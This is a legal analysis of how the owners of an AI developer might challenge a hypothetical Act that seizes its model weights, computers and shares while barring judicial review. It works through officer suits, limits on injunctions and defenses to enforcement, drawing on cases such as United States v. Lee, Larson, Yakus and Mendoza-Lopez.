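A company that must hand over its shares before it can sue would rather have a court stop the handover or order the shares returned than wait for payment. The AI developer's owners would want such an order even more, because clause 6 may prevent them from collecting money. But the United States is immune from suits for property as well as money, so they would sue the Director instead.

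Sovereign immunity does not appear in the Constitution's text. American courts inherited it from England, where nobody could sue the Crown in its own courts without its permission. Its defenders now rely mostly on the practical argument that one plaintiff should not be able to halt the government's work. But the United States can act only through people, and courts can give them orders. In an officer suit, the court treats an official who lacks lawful authority as a private wrongdoer, so an order against the official does not count as an order against the United States. This is partly a fiction, since the Justice Department usually defends the official and the government loses the property if the plaintiff wins.

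### The heir to Arlington

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1882). Mary Lee, the wife of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, held the 1,100-acre Arlington estate, across the Potomac River from Washington, for her lifetime. The Union army occupied it in May 1861. Congress then taxed property in the rebel States, and she owed $92.07. A relative tried to pay, but according to HistoryNet, the tax commissioners would accept the money only from her in person, so she would have had to cross the front lines. In January 1864 the commissioners sold the estate for unpaid tax and bought it for the government. Five months later, the secretary of war turned the grounds around the house into a military cemetery.

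Her eldest son, Custis Lee, was next in line to own the estate. In 1877 he sued in a Virginia court, using ejectment, the ordinary action for recovering land from a wrongful occupant. He did not name the United States as a defendant. After the case moved to federal court, he kept only two defendants: Frederick Kaufman, who held the 200-acre cemetery for the government, and Richard Strong, who held nearly all the rest. The attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the case because the land was public property, but insisted that the United States was not submitting to the court. The judge refused, and the jury found for Lee.

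All nine justices agreed that the tax sale was invalid, because officials who refuse a payment cannot sell the land for nonpayment. They split five to four on whether Lee could sue. Justice Miller's majority opinion accepted that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. But he wrote that all officials are "creatures of the law", so Kaufman and Strong could not win merely by saying that the president had ordered them to hold the land. They had to show lawful authority, and neither the president nor Congress could authorize anyone to take the land without paying for it. Miller added that the judgment did not bind the United States, which could still sue to establish its title, or condemn the land and pay for it.

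Justice Gray replied for the dissenters that a government can hold land only through its agents, so a court that removes the agents removes the government. That is a fair description of what happened at Arlington, but Miller had the better argument about consequences. Under Gray's rule, the army could have occupied any house in the country, and no court could have examined whether it had the right to. Lee could not have sued for compensation either, because the Tucker Act was not passed until five years later.

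Lee never regained practical use of his home. Montgomery Meigs, the general who proposed the cemetery, had intended the graves to make the house uninhabitable if the family returned. Congress bought the estate for $150,000 in March 1883, three months after the ruling, according to Arlington National Cemetery's *Arlington House, The Robert E. Lee Memorial*.

### How Larson and Malone narrowed the rule

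In *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of Miller's reasoning, which had seemed to cover any official who wrongly held someone else's property. The War Assets Administration, which sold surplus property after the Second World War, had agreed to sell a company 10,000 tons of coal from an army camp in Texas. The company offered a letter of credit, but the agency insisted on a cash deposit, cancelled the sale and found another buyer. The company said it already owned the coal and sued the head of the agency for an injunction.

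Chief Justice Vinson wrote that the court must ask whose conduct the order would control, regardless of who is named as the defendant. An official who misreads a contract while doing his job is still acting for the government, and the government "cannot be stopped in its tracks" by any plaintiff with a disputed claim to property. Vinson allowed two exceptions. A court may give orders to an official if he exceeds the powers Congress granted him, or if those powers or the way he uses them violate the Constitution. He gave habeas corpus against a prison warden as an example of the second exception.

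Vinson fitted *Lee* into the second exception as well. He read the case as holding that Lee won because the officers were keeping Lee's land without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. He added in a footnote that if the owner can sue the United States for compensation, the taking does not violate the Fifth Amendment and the exception does not apply. The coal company lost because it could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Claims.

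In *Malone v. Bowdoin* (1962), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to land. The plaintiffs had brought an ejectment action against a Forest Service officer in Georgia, just as Lee had against Kaufman and Strong. Because they did not allege that the officer had exceeded his authority or that the government had taken the land unconstitutionally, the Court held that the suit was really against the United States. Justice Douglas, who had joined *Larson* because he thought it the right rule for sales of government property, dissented.

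After *Malone*, an owner could rely on *Lee* only by claiming a taking without compensation. The Tucker Act, passed in 1887, normally defeated that claim by making compensation available. Clause 6 would remove that remedy, so the owners could say, as Lee could, that officials had taken their property and that no court would make the government pay.

The government would answer that the board in clause 4 will pay them. But Vinson's footnote refers to "a suit for compensation against the sovereign", and an unreviewable board is not a court. The government's answer would be even weaker if the board paid only a third of the market price.

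### What clause 6 takes away

Owners have seldom needed these exceptions in recent decades. In 1976 Congress amended the Administrative Procedure Act to consent to suits against federal agencies and officials for anything other than money damages. Plaintiffs can now name the agency, and the judge does not have to decide whether the official was acting for the government. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor thought Congress had withdrawn this consent for David Patchak's suit, and clause 6 would withdraw it for the developer's.

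But a suit that never needed the government's consent can continue without it. If the Act contained clause 6 but not clause 5, the developer would be in roughly the same position as owners before 1976, who could sometimes act quickly. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued Sawyer, not Truman or the United States, and two of them had lawyers at a judge's house that night. A different judge refused a temporary order the next day, but a third granted an injunction three weeks later. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

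No statute authorized the steel seizure. The Director would be relying on a statute, so the developer would have to show either that the Director had exceeded the authority it grants or that the statute was unconstitutional. Clause 6 affects those two claims differently.

| Claim | Remedy today | Remedy after clause 6, if a court were open |
|---|---|---|
| The Director exceeded the Act | An order under the Administrative Procedure Act | An officer suit, but only for an extreme violation |
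| Clause 1 takes property without just compensation | Money from the Court of Federal Claims, and normally no order | An officer suit to stop the seizure or recover the property |
| Clause 1 is a bill of attainder | An order under the Administrative Procedure Act | An officer suit for an order |

### When the Director exceeds the Act

Suppose the developer rents some of its computers from a cloud company, and the Director seizes those too. Clause 1 covers only the developer's own computers, so the cloud company would argue that the Director had no authority to take the rented ones. *Larson*'s first exception would allow the claim despite sovereign immunity, but the company would also need a right to sue. Without the Administrative Procedure Act, it would have to rely on an older, judge-made form of review for official acts that are *ultra vires*, or beyond the official's powers.

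The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) makes that review very hard to get. The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and a local ranching and oil business argued that federal law did not allow such a site. The statute lets only a "party" to the licensing proceeding go to court, and neither challenger was a party. They argued that they could sue anyway because the commission had acted entirely outside its powers. The Court rejected this argument, six to three. The three dissenters thought the license was illegal, but they did not adopt the argument either.

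Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the agency must have done something that a statute specifically prohibits, and that an ordinary mistake about the extent of its authority is not enough. His model was *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which the labor board put 9 nonprofessionals into a bargaining unit with 233 professional employees. The law said that the board "shall not" do this unless most of the professionals voted for it, and the board had refused to hold a vote. Kavanaugh quoted an appeals court's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

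The cloud company would probably fail this test. Clause 1 does not authorize the Director to take rented computers, but nothing in the Act specifically forbids it, and the government could call the seizure a simple misreading of the word "computers". To restrain the Director, a drafter would have to write prohibitions into the Act, such as a ban on giving the weights to the developer's competitors.

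Kavanaugh also wrote that this review is unavailable if Congress has set up a scheme that forecloses all other forms of judicial review. The government would quote that sentence in support of clause 5. The company could fairly reply that the word "other" implies that Congress left at least one form open, as it had for the nuclear license. But that reply may not help much, because Congress can probably bar purely statutory claims altogether.

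Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought the ruling could also limit challenges to presidential actions. The ruling matters most to people who cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act, and clause 6 would put everyone harmed by the Act in that position.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, the Supreme Court rejected the broad rule that any official who acts without statutory authority violates the separation of powers. The cloud company would therefore have trouble relying on that rule to make its complaint a constitutional one. It would do better to argue that the Director took its computers without paying for them.

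### When the Act itself is unconstitutional

The developer itself claims that Congress could not transfer its weights and computers on these terms. That claim does not depend on how the Director interprets the Act, and it clearly fits *Larson*'s second exception. *NRC v. Texas* should not bar it, because that case concerned statutory limits on an agency.

*Larson* does give the government one more argument. Vinson noted that even a suit against an unconstitutional act may fail if it would require the court to dispose of "unquestionably sovereign property". Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, also cited older railroad cases for the rule that a plaintiff cannot use an officer suit to obtain property the government holds title to, even if it acquired that title under an unconstitutional law. Clause 1 makes the weights, computers and shares the property of the United States, so the government could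 argue that the owners are asking for federal property.

The owners would answer that an invalid clause transfers nothing. In *Lee*, the government also had a certificate of title, and the Court still examined whether the tax sale behind it was valid. If a statute could defeat an officer suit just by declaring that the government owned the property, *Lee* would give owners no protection. The owners should win this point, although the railroad cases make that less certain.

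They would also be asking for a modest order. A judge could order the Director to stay out of the data center, or to leave it, without making the Treasury spend money or telling the Director how to run a program.

### Whether Congress may forbid injunctions

Congress could try to keep the courts open but limit what they can order. It might replace clause 5 with a provision barring any court from issuing an injunction against the Director. The government would cite *Lauf v. E. G. Shinner & Co.* (1938), in which the Supreme Court enforced the 1932 limits on labor injunctions.

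In *Lauf*, a union picketed a company's five meat markets in Milwaukee to make the company force its employees to join. None of the employees belonged to the union. A federal judge ordered the picketing to stop, but the Supreme Court reversed because the judge had not made the findings that the 1932 law required, for example that the employer would suffer serious harm and that the police could not or would not protect its property. The law therefore made injunctions much harder to get but did not abolish them. It was also regulating a dispute between private parties, and the company could still sue for damages.

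In *Truax v. Corrigan* (1921), however, the Court struck down an Arizona law that stopped state judges from issuing injunctions against certain pickets. Five justices thought the law deprived a restaurant owner of property without due process and denied him equal protection. Few lawyers would rely heavily on *Truax* today, because it comes from a period when the Court often struck down labor laws for reasons it later abandoned.

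The government could find more recent support in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015). Companies that cared for people with disabilities in Idaho sued two state officials, claiming that the State's Medicaid payments were lower than federal law required. They argued that the Constitution itself let them sue, because it makes federal law supreme over state law. Justice Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority that judges created the remedy of injunctions against officials, and that it is "subject to express and implied statutory limitations". Congress had let federal officials withhold money from a State that broke the rules, and the majority inferred that Congress did not want private lawsuits as well.

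In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court traced federal judges' power to issue injunctions to a statute, the Judiciary Act of 1789. Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* explains that six justices found that injunctions protecting everyone in the country, rather than just the plaintiffs, likely exceed the authority Congress gave judges in that Act. Justice Barrett reasoned that the Act allows only the kinds of relief that courts of equity, which traditionally issued injunctions, gave at the founding. "Nothing like a universal injunction" existed then or for more than a century afterwards, she wrote, as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at nationwide injunctions*. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Freezing Universal Injunctions Is Frustrating*, notes that Congress could pass a new law allowing broader injunctions. By the same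 reasoning, Congress could also limit injunctions further by statute.

Together, these rulings give the government a respectable argument that injunctions are a judge-made remedy resting on a statute, so Congress can presumably take them away. But none of the rulings left someone who had a valid constitutional claim without a remedy. The employer in *Lauf* could seek damages. The Idaho companies were suing to enforce a federal statute, which an agency could still enforce for them. After *CASA*, a judge can still protect each plaintiff who sues.

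Congress could therefore probably forbid injunctions against the seizure if it kept the Tucker Act, because the owners would at least be paid. The same bar would be much harder to defend alongside clause 6, since trying to abolish both remedies would give judges a strong reason to preserve one of them. The Justice Department itself told the Supreme Court in *DeVillier* that an owner who cannot get compensation may seek an order to stop the taking.

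The owners should also have little difficulty meeting the historical test in *CASA*. In 1819 Ohio officials took about $100,000 from the Bank of the United States to collect an unconstitutional state tax. A federal court ordered them to return it, and in *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824) the Supreme Court largely upheld the order. The defendants were state officials, but the case shows that early American courts used equity to undo an unconstitutional seizure. Ejectment is even older, and it is not an injunction, so a clause that banned only injunctions would not have blocked Custis Lee's ejectment suit. An owner of movable goods such as computers could use replevin, the equivalent action.

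*CASA* would, however, affect who has to sue, because the shares belong to thousands of investors rather than to the developer. If one pension fund sued alone, a judge might protect only that fund's 1 percent and let the Director vote the other 99. The investors would need to bring a class action, which *CASA* still allows.

### What an order could return

The best precedent for recovering shares is *Land v. Dollar* (1947). The Dollar family and its associates had transferred control of their shipping line to the US Maritime Commission. They later sued the commissioners, claiming they had only pledged the shares as security for a debt they had since repaid. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, and later explained in *Larson* that the family had alleged that the commissioners exceeded the commission's statutory powers. The family won, but officials resisted handing over the shares, and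 in 1951 an appeals court held Sawyer, the same secretary of commerce, in contempt. The two sides settled in 1952 by selling the shares and dividing the money.

Investors in the developer could face a similar delay. A court could restore their names to the share register, but it could not easily reverse what the company had done while the Director controlled it. Computers would be easier to return, but they would have lost much of their value after several years of litigation.

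A court order would be most useful if it came before the Director took the weights, because officials could copy them within days, or even hours. The steel companies waited three weeks for their injunction, but that delay did limited harm because the same managers kept the mills running. The developer could not sue over a bill that was not yet law, but it could prepare its papers in advance and ask for a temporary order within minutes of the president's signature.

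The developer might still not get a temporary order, because a judge weighs the public interest as well as the strength of the case, and the government would say that any delay endangered national security. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. The developer could show a much greater loss than Anthropic did, but even a judge who thought clause 1 was probably unconstitutional might hesitate to stop a seizure that Congress had called urgent.

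Returning the weights would achieve less once the government had a copy. If the Director had removed the developer's own copies, getting them back would let the developer run its models and serve its customers again, but it would not restore the developer's control over who else could use the weights. To restore that control, the judge would have to order the Director to delete every copy, stop using the weights and disclose under oath who had received them. Some copies would be on classified systems that the judge could not easily inspect, so compliance would depend heavily on officials' honesty and their fear of being held in contempt.

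Such an order could still be valuable. A trade secret does not lose its protection merely because someone has seen it, so if only officials with a duty of secrecy had used the weights, deleting the copies would restore most of what the developer had lost. If the Director had published the weights, no order could make them secret again. If a rival company had already received a copy, the developer might have to sue it separately, because an injunction normally binds only the defendant and anyone acting together with the defendant.

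An officer suit would not compensate the developer for the government's past use of the weights, because that money would have to come from the Treasury. Sovereign immunity would not prevent the developer from suing the Director personally for damages. But the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow damages suits against federal officials for violating the Constitution, and no official could pay the value of a $600 billion company.

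A late victory might still bring the owners some money indirectly. Congress paid Custis Lee because it wanted to keep the cemetery. Similarly, if federal agencies depended on the developer's models by the time the developer won, an order to stop using them would give the government a strong reason to buy the weights, even though clause 6 had stopped the owners from suing for payment.

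## Defending against enforcement of an order

In an officer suit the company still has to start the case, and most of the hypothetical Act's barriers block plaintiffs. The company could instead refuse an order and wait. Clause 2 makes anyone who disobeys the Director subject to fines and prosecution, so the government might then have to file the case, and the company would only have to answer it.

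Henry Hart, who argued in 1953 that people whom the government coerces are entitled to be heard by some court, thought Congress had much less freedom in enforcement cases. In his view, Congress may choose not to use the courts at all, but if it asks a judge to punish someone for disobeying an order, the judge must be free to decide whether the order was lawful. Otherwise a court would be punishing people for disobeying an order that no court had reviewed.

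Congress needs judges to enforce its penalties, so it would want a court that could punish the company but not hear its defense. Congress created a similar arrangement during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court allowed it within limits.

### Wartime beef prices

The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let a federal administrator set maximum prices for most goods. Anyone subject to a price rule had 60 days to send the administrator a written protest. The administrator had to respond within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of the rule, whichever was later. If the administrator denied the protest, the objector had 30 days to take the case to a new Emergency Court of Appeals, whose members the chief justice picked from the existing federal judges. The loser could then ask the Supreme Court for review.

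No court could suspend a price rule in the meantime. The Act also barred every other court, "Federal, State, or Territorial", from considering whether a rule was valid. Congress feared that 85 district courts and 11 appeals courts would otherwise issue conflicting rulings while prices rose.

Some wholesale beef dealers in New Jersey asked a district court to stop the local US attorney from prosecuting them, without first filing a protest. They complained that the administrator had capped the price of their beef but not the price of live cattle, so they could not buy meat cheaply enough to resell it. In *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could send all such suits to the Emergency Court, because the Constitution does not require Congress to let any particular lower court issue injunctions. The dealers also argued that the Act left no court able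 to rule on its constitutionality. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Emergency Court could set aside any rule that was "not in accordance with law", which included an unconstitutional rule.

*Lockerty* left open whether a dealer could challenge a price rule as a defense to a criminal charge. Albert Yakus and other Massachusetts wholesalers raised that question the next year. The administrator had issued a revised beef rule on December 10, 1942, and they knowingly broke it within eight days. They never protested the rule, and the 60 days for doing so had passed by the time they were indicted. At trial they offered to prove that no wholesaler, however efficient, could obey the rule without losing money. The court excluded this evidence as irrelevant, and juries convicted them.

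The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, six to three, in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Chief Justice Stone reasoned that people often lose constitutional rights by failing to raise them in time before a tribunal that could decide them. Shippers and railroads, for example, had long faced prosecution for departing from official freight rates, even though they could challenge those rates only in a separate proceeding. Stone also pointed out that the Act did not force anyone to sell beef, so the dealers could have stopped selling while they challenged the rule.

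Justice Rutledge, joined in dissent by Justice Murphy, agreed that Congress could send challenges to one court and forbid temporary orders against the rules, because the lid on prices had to "go on tight, and stay tight". But he objected to the criminal trials. "It is one thing for Congress to withhold jurisdiction", he wrote, but another to grant it and make judges use it without regard to the Constitution. He imagined a rule that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one religion than for those of another. On the majority's reasoning, a court might have to convict a merchant for charging what competitors lawfully charged, merely because the merchant had missed the 60-day deadline.

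Stone had a good answer to dealers who had done nothing for two months, but these dealers were convicted for sales in the first eight days, when nobody could have obtained a ruling. The majority did not decide whether the government could convict someone who was already pursuing a protest, or whether a defendant could attack a rule that was unconstitutional on its face. Rutledge was right that the Court could not call the procedure adequate without answering the first question. That June, Congress improved the procedure by letting defendants ask the trial judge for permission to take their objections to the Emergency Court.

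Justice Owen Roberts called the Emergency Court's review a "solemn farce". Of the 31 decisions he found, the court had dismissed the complaint in 28 and sent the other three cases back to the administrator.

### Why one open court mattered

Stone's argument depended on the dealers' access to the Emergency Court. The Constitution did not require their challenge to be heard "in one tribunal, rather than in another", he wrote, so long as some procedure gave them a hearing and adequate judicial review. A person can fairly lose an argument by not raising it in court, but only if a court was available to hear it. On the same day, in *Bowles v. Willingham*, the U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that Congress could restrict when state courts hear federal questions, but landlords who objected to federal rent limits could still use the Emergency Court.

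According to the Senate committee that recommended the bill, the criminal courts in *Yakus* could not review the administrator's rules but could still decide whether the price control statute was constitutional. The justices themselves considered and rejected the dealers' argument that Congress had given the administrator too much power. *Yakus* therefore does not support a trial in which nobody may challenge the statute behind the charge.

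Clause 5 tries to prevent both kinds of challenge and provides no Emergency Court to hear them. The company could quote *Yakus* against the government, because Stone wrote that a separate procedure would be objectionable if it denied defendants "an adequate opportunity to be heard on the question of validity". The company could also cite Stone's remark that the dealers were free to stop selling beef, because the Director can order the company to act, and closing the business would not necessarily satisfy the order.

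### Draft orders and deportation orders

A military draft case two years later involved a statute that made draft board decisions "final" and provided no court review. Estep, a Jehovah's Witness, told his local draft board that he was a minister and therefore exempt. The board disagreed, and an appeal board upheld its decision. He reported as ordered, and the Navy accepted him, but he refused to be inducted. At his trial, he tried to argue that the local board had acted arbitrarily and had withheld documents from the appeal board. The judge refused to hear the defense and sentenced Estep to five years in prison.

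In *Estep v. United States* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Douglas wrote that making a draft board's decisions "final" stopped courts from reweighing the evidence, but did not stop a defendant from showing that the board had exceeded its authority, for instance by classifying someone without any basis in fact. He could not readily believe that Congress wanted to imprison people for disobeying unlawful orders. He also noted that a prisoner might raise the same objection later through habeas corpus, so courts might convict people only to release them. Justice Frankfurter, who agreed only with the result, objected that more than forty appeals judges had read "final" literally.

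Estep had completed the draft procedure, but the defendant in *Falbo v. United States* (1944) had refused to report while steps remained, and the Court would not hear his objection. A company that disobeyed the Director without first using an available appeal would risk the same result.

The majority in *Estep* interpreted a statute, so Congress could try to override the decision with clearer language. Murphy went further in a separate opinion, writing that punishing Estep without hearing his defense would violate due process even if Congress had clearly intended it. Rutledge, also writing separately, added that *Yakus* did not cover a defendant who had no chance to challenge an order before or during the trial.

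In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), five justices adopted a constitutional rule close to that view. The government had deported two Mexican men after a group hearing, then prosecuted them when they returned. The prior deportation was part of the crime. The men argued that the immigration judge had not properly explained their rights, so they had not knowingly given up their chance to appeal. The statute did not let them make this argument at the criminal trial.

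Justice Marshall held that when the government uses an administrative order to prove part of a crime, due process requires that the defendant have had some meaningful opportunity for a court to review the order. If defects in the administrative hearing took that opportunity away, the criminal court has to provide the review. Marshall distinguished *Yakus* partly because of the wartime emergency, but mainly because another court had been available.

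This is the best precedent for an engineer prosecuted for disobeying the Director. It is binding, rests on the Constitution, and covers a statute that allowed no challenge. The government could answer that a deportation order comes from a hearing about one person, while the Director might issue general rules to the whole company. But that difference hardly justifies denying the engineer any review.

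### An agency's reading of the law

A defendant may also argue that an official has misread a valid statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) made that easier. A chiropractic practice had sued a healthcare company over unsolicited fax advertisements, on behalf of everyone who received them. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the relevant law did not cover faxes that arrive through online services. Nobody challenged the ruling within the 60 days allowed. The lower courts considered themselves bound by it, which reduced the practice's claim to 12 faxes and $6,000.

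The justices reversed, six to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, a court enforcing a statute must decide for itself what the statute means, even if there was an earlier opportunity to sue the agency. He distinguished *Yakus* because the price control law had expressly forbidden other courts even to "consider" a rule's validity, and because the country needed quick answers in wartime. Three major environmental laws contain similar express bans. In a footnote, he warned that such bans may violate due process, especially for parties who did not exist or had no good reason to sue when the agency acted.

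Justice Kagan, dissenting, objected that a company could now fly plutonium across the country in breach of a safety rule and challenge the rule only if it got caught. But she agreed that someone who had no adequate earlier opportunity for review could raise the challenge later. All nine justices therefore read existing law to protect a defendant in the developer's position. But they found that protection mainly in the Administrative Procedure Act, which clause 5 would override. The developer would therefore have to persuade a court to adopt Kavanaugh's footnote as a constitutional holding.

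A successful defense might also have limited effect. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), observes that a court can reject an agency's reading of a statute without invalidating its order. If a judge refused to fine the developer because the Director had misread the Act, the Director could still apply the same reading to the developer's suppliers and argue for it before another judge.

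### If the Director has to ask a court for fines

Suppose the Director orders the developer to give a defense contractor a copy of its model weights by Friday, and the developer refuses. In one version of clause 2, the government must ask a district court to fine the developer $5 million for each day it disobeys.

The drafter would first have to fix clause 5, because it bars courts from hearing "any claim about the Act", which includes the government's own demand for a fine. If the drafter exempted the government's cases, the developer would argue that clause 5 still covers only claims, not defenses. *Estep* and the clear-statement rule both support that reading, and a judge would have good reason to adopt it.

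If the drafter wrote "claim or defense" instead, the Act would let the government seek enforcement in court but bar the developer from answering on the main point, which is the problem Rutledge described. That would also come close to dictating who wins, which *Klein* forbids. The judge would probably refuse to enforce the ban, at least for constitutional defenses. In a criminal case, *Mendoza-Lopez* would make that refusal much easier to justify.

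Clause 6 would not help the government, because the developer would not be suing it. The developer could also use the Takings Clause without asking for money. The raisin growers in *Horne* had refused to hand over part of their crop, and the government demanded about $480,000 for the missing raisins plus a $200,000 penalty. In 2013 the Supreme Court let them raise the Takings Clause as a defense instead of making them pay first and then sue for compensation. Two years later they won and owed nothing. The developer would make the same argument about its weights, and it would still have them during the case.

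If the defense failed, however, the developer would owe $2.5 billion in fines for a case lasting 500 days. The Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a legislature may not make penalties so heavy that nobody dares to test a law in court. But in *Wadley Southern Railway v. Georgia* (1915) it upheld a $1,000 fine on a railroad that had passed up a chance to challenge the order before breaking it. Clause 5 gives the developer no such chance, so a judge might well cancel fines that built up while the developer argued a reasonable objection, though the developer could not count on this.

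A company can treat a fine as a cost, but an engineer who disobeys the order might go to prison. An honest belief that the order was unconstitutional would probably not be a defense if the judge later upheld it. The Director might therefore secure compliance more easily by threatening a few employees than by fining their employer.

The government could also ask the judge to order compliance. The developer could oppose that request with the same defenses, but it would generally have to obey any order the judge issued while it appealed. Disobeying the Director may let the developer argue that the Director was wrong, but it would usually lose that chance if it then disobeyed the judge. In 1946 the government was running the nation's coal mines after another seizure, and the miners' union struck in defiance of a judge's temporary order. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), a majority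 of the justices held that the union had to obey the order until a court set it aside, even though the union argued that the judge had no power to issue it. They cut the union's $3.5 million fine to $700,000 on condition that it complied.

### If the Director acts alone

In another version of clause 2, the Director responds to disobedience by taking control of the developer's bank accounts and data centers without going to court. Federal staff arrive at the data center, and the banks are told to accept only the Director's signature.

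The developer may have the same constitutional objections as before, but it has no case in which to raise them as a defense, so it must sue, and clauses 5 and 6 apply in full. Delay now helps the government, which already has the weights and the money. The developer may also struggle to pay its lawyers.

*Yakus* gives the government some support for acting before a hearing. Stone listed things officials could do without one, including collecting taxes, destroying property that threatened public health and requisitioning supplies for a war. But he described these as summary actions "subject to later judicial review". The Director could therefore rely on that list to defend a quick seizure in a real emergency if Congress let the D.C. Circuit review it afterwards, but not to defend a seizure that no court may ever review.

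The Director might still need a court if someone refused to cooperate. Officials can seize a server, but they may not be able to read encrypted weights without a key that only a few engineers know. If an engineer refused to provide the key and the government prosecuted, the engineer could raise a constitutional defense. A bank that refused to surrender an account could force a similar case, though most banks would probably comply, since the money is not theirs.

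Physical resistance would be a serious mistake because forcibly obstructing federal officers is a crime, and courts seldom accept the defense that the officers' instructions were unlawful. A guard who blocked the data center's entrance could go to prison even if the developer later proved the seizure unconstitutional.

A careful developer would therefore try to get the government into court before a seizure. It might obey most orders but refuse one where the penalty for disobeying was a small fine, such as an order to file a weekly report, and then challenge the whole Act when the government sued. But a Director with the power to act alone could ignore the missing report and take over the data center, leaving the developer with no lawsuit in which to raise its defense.
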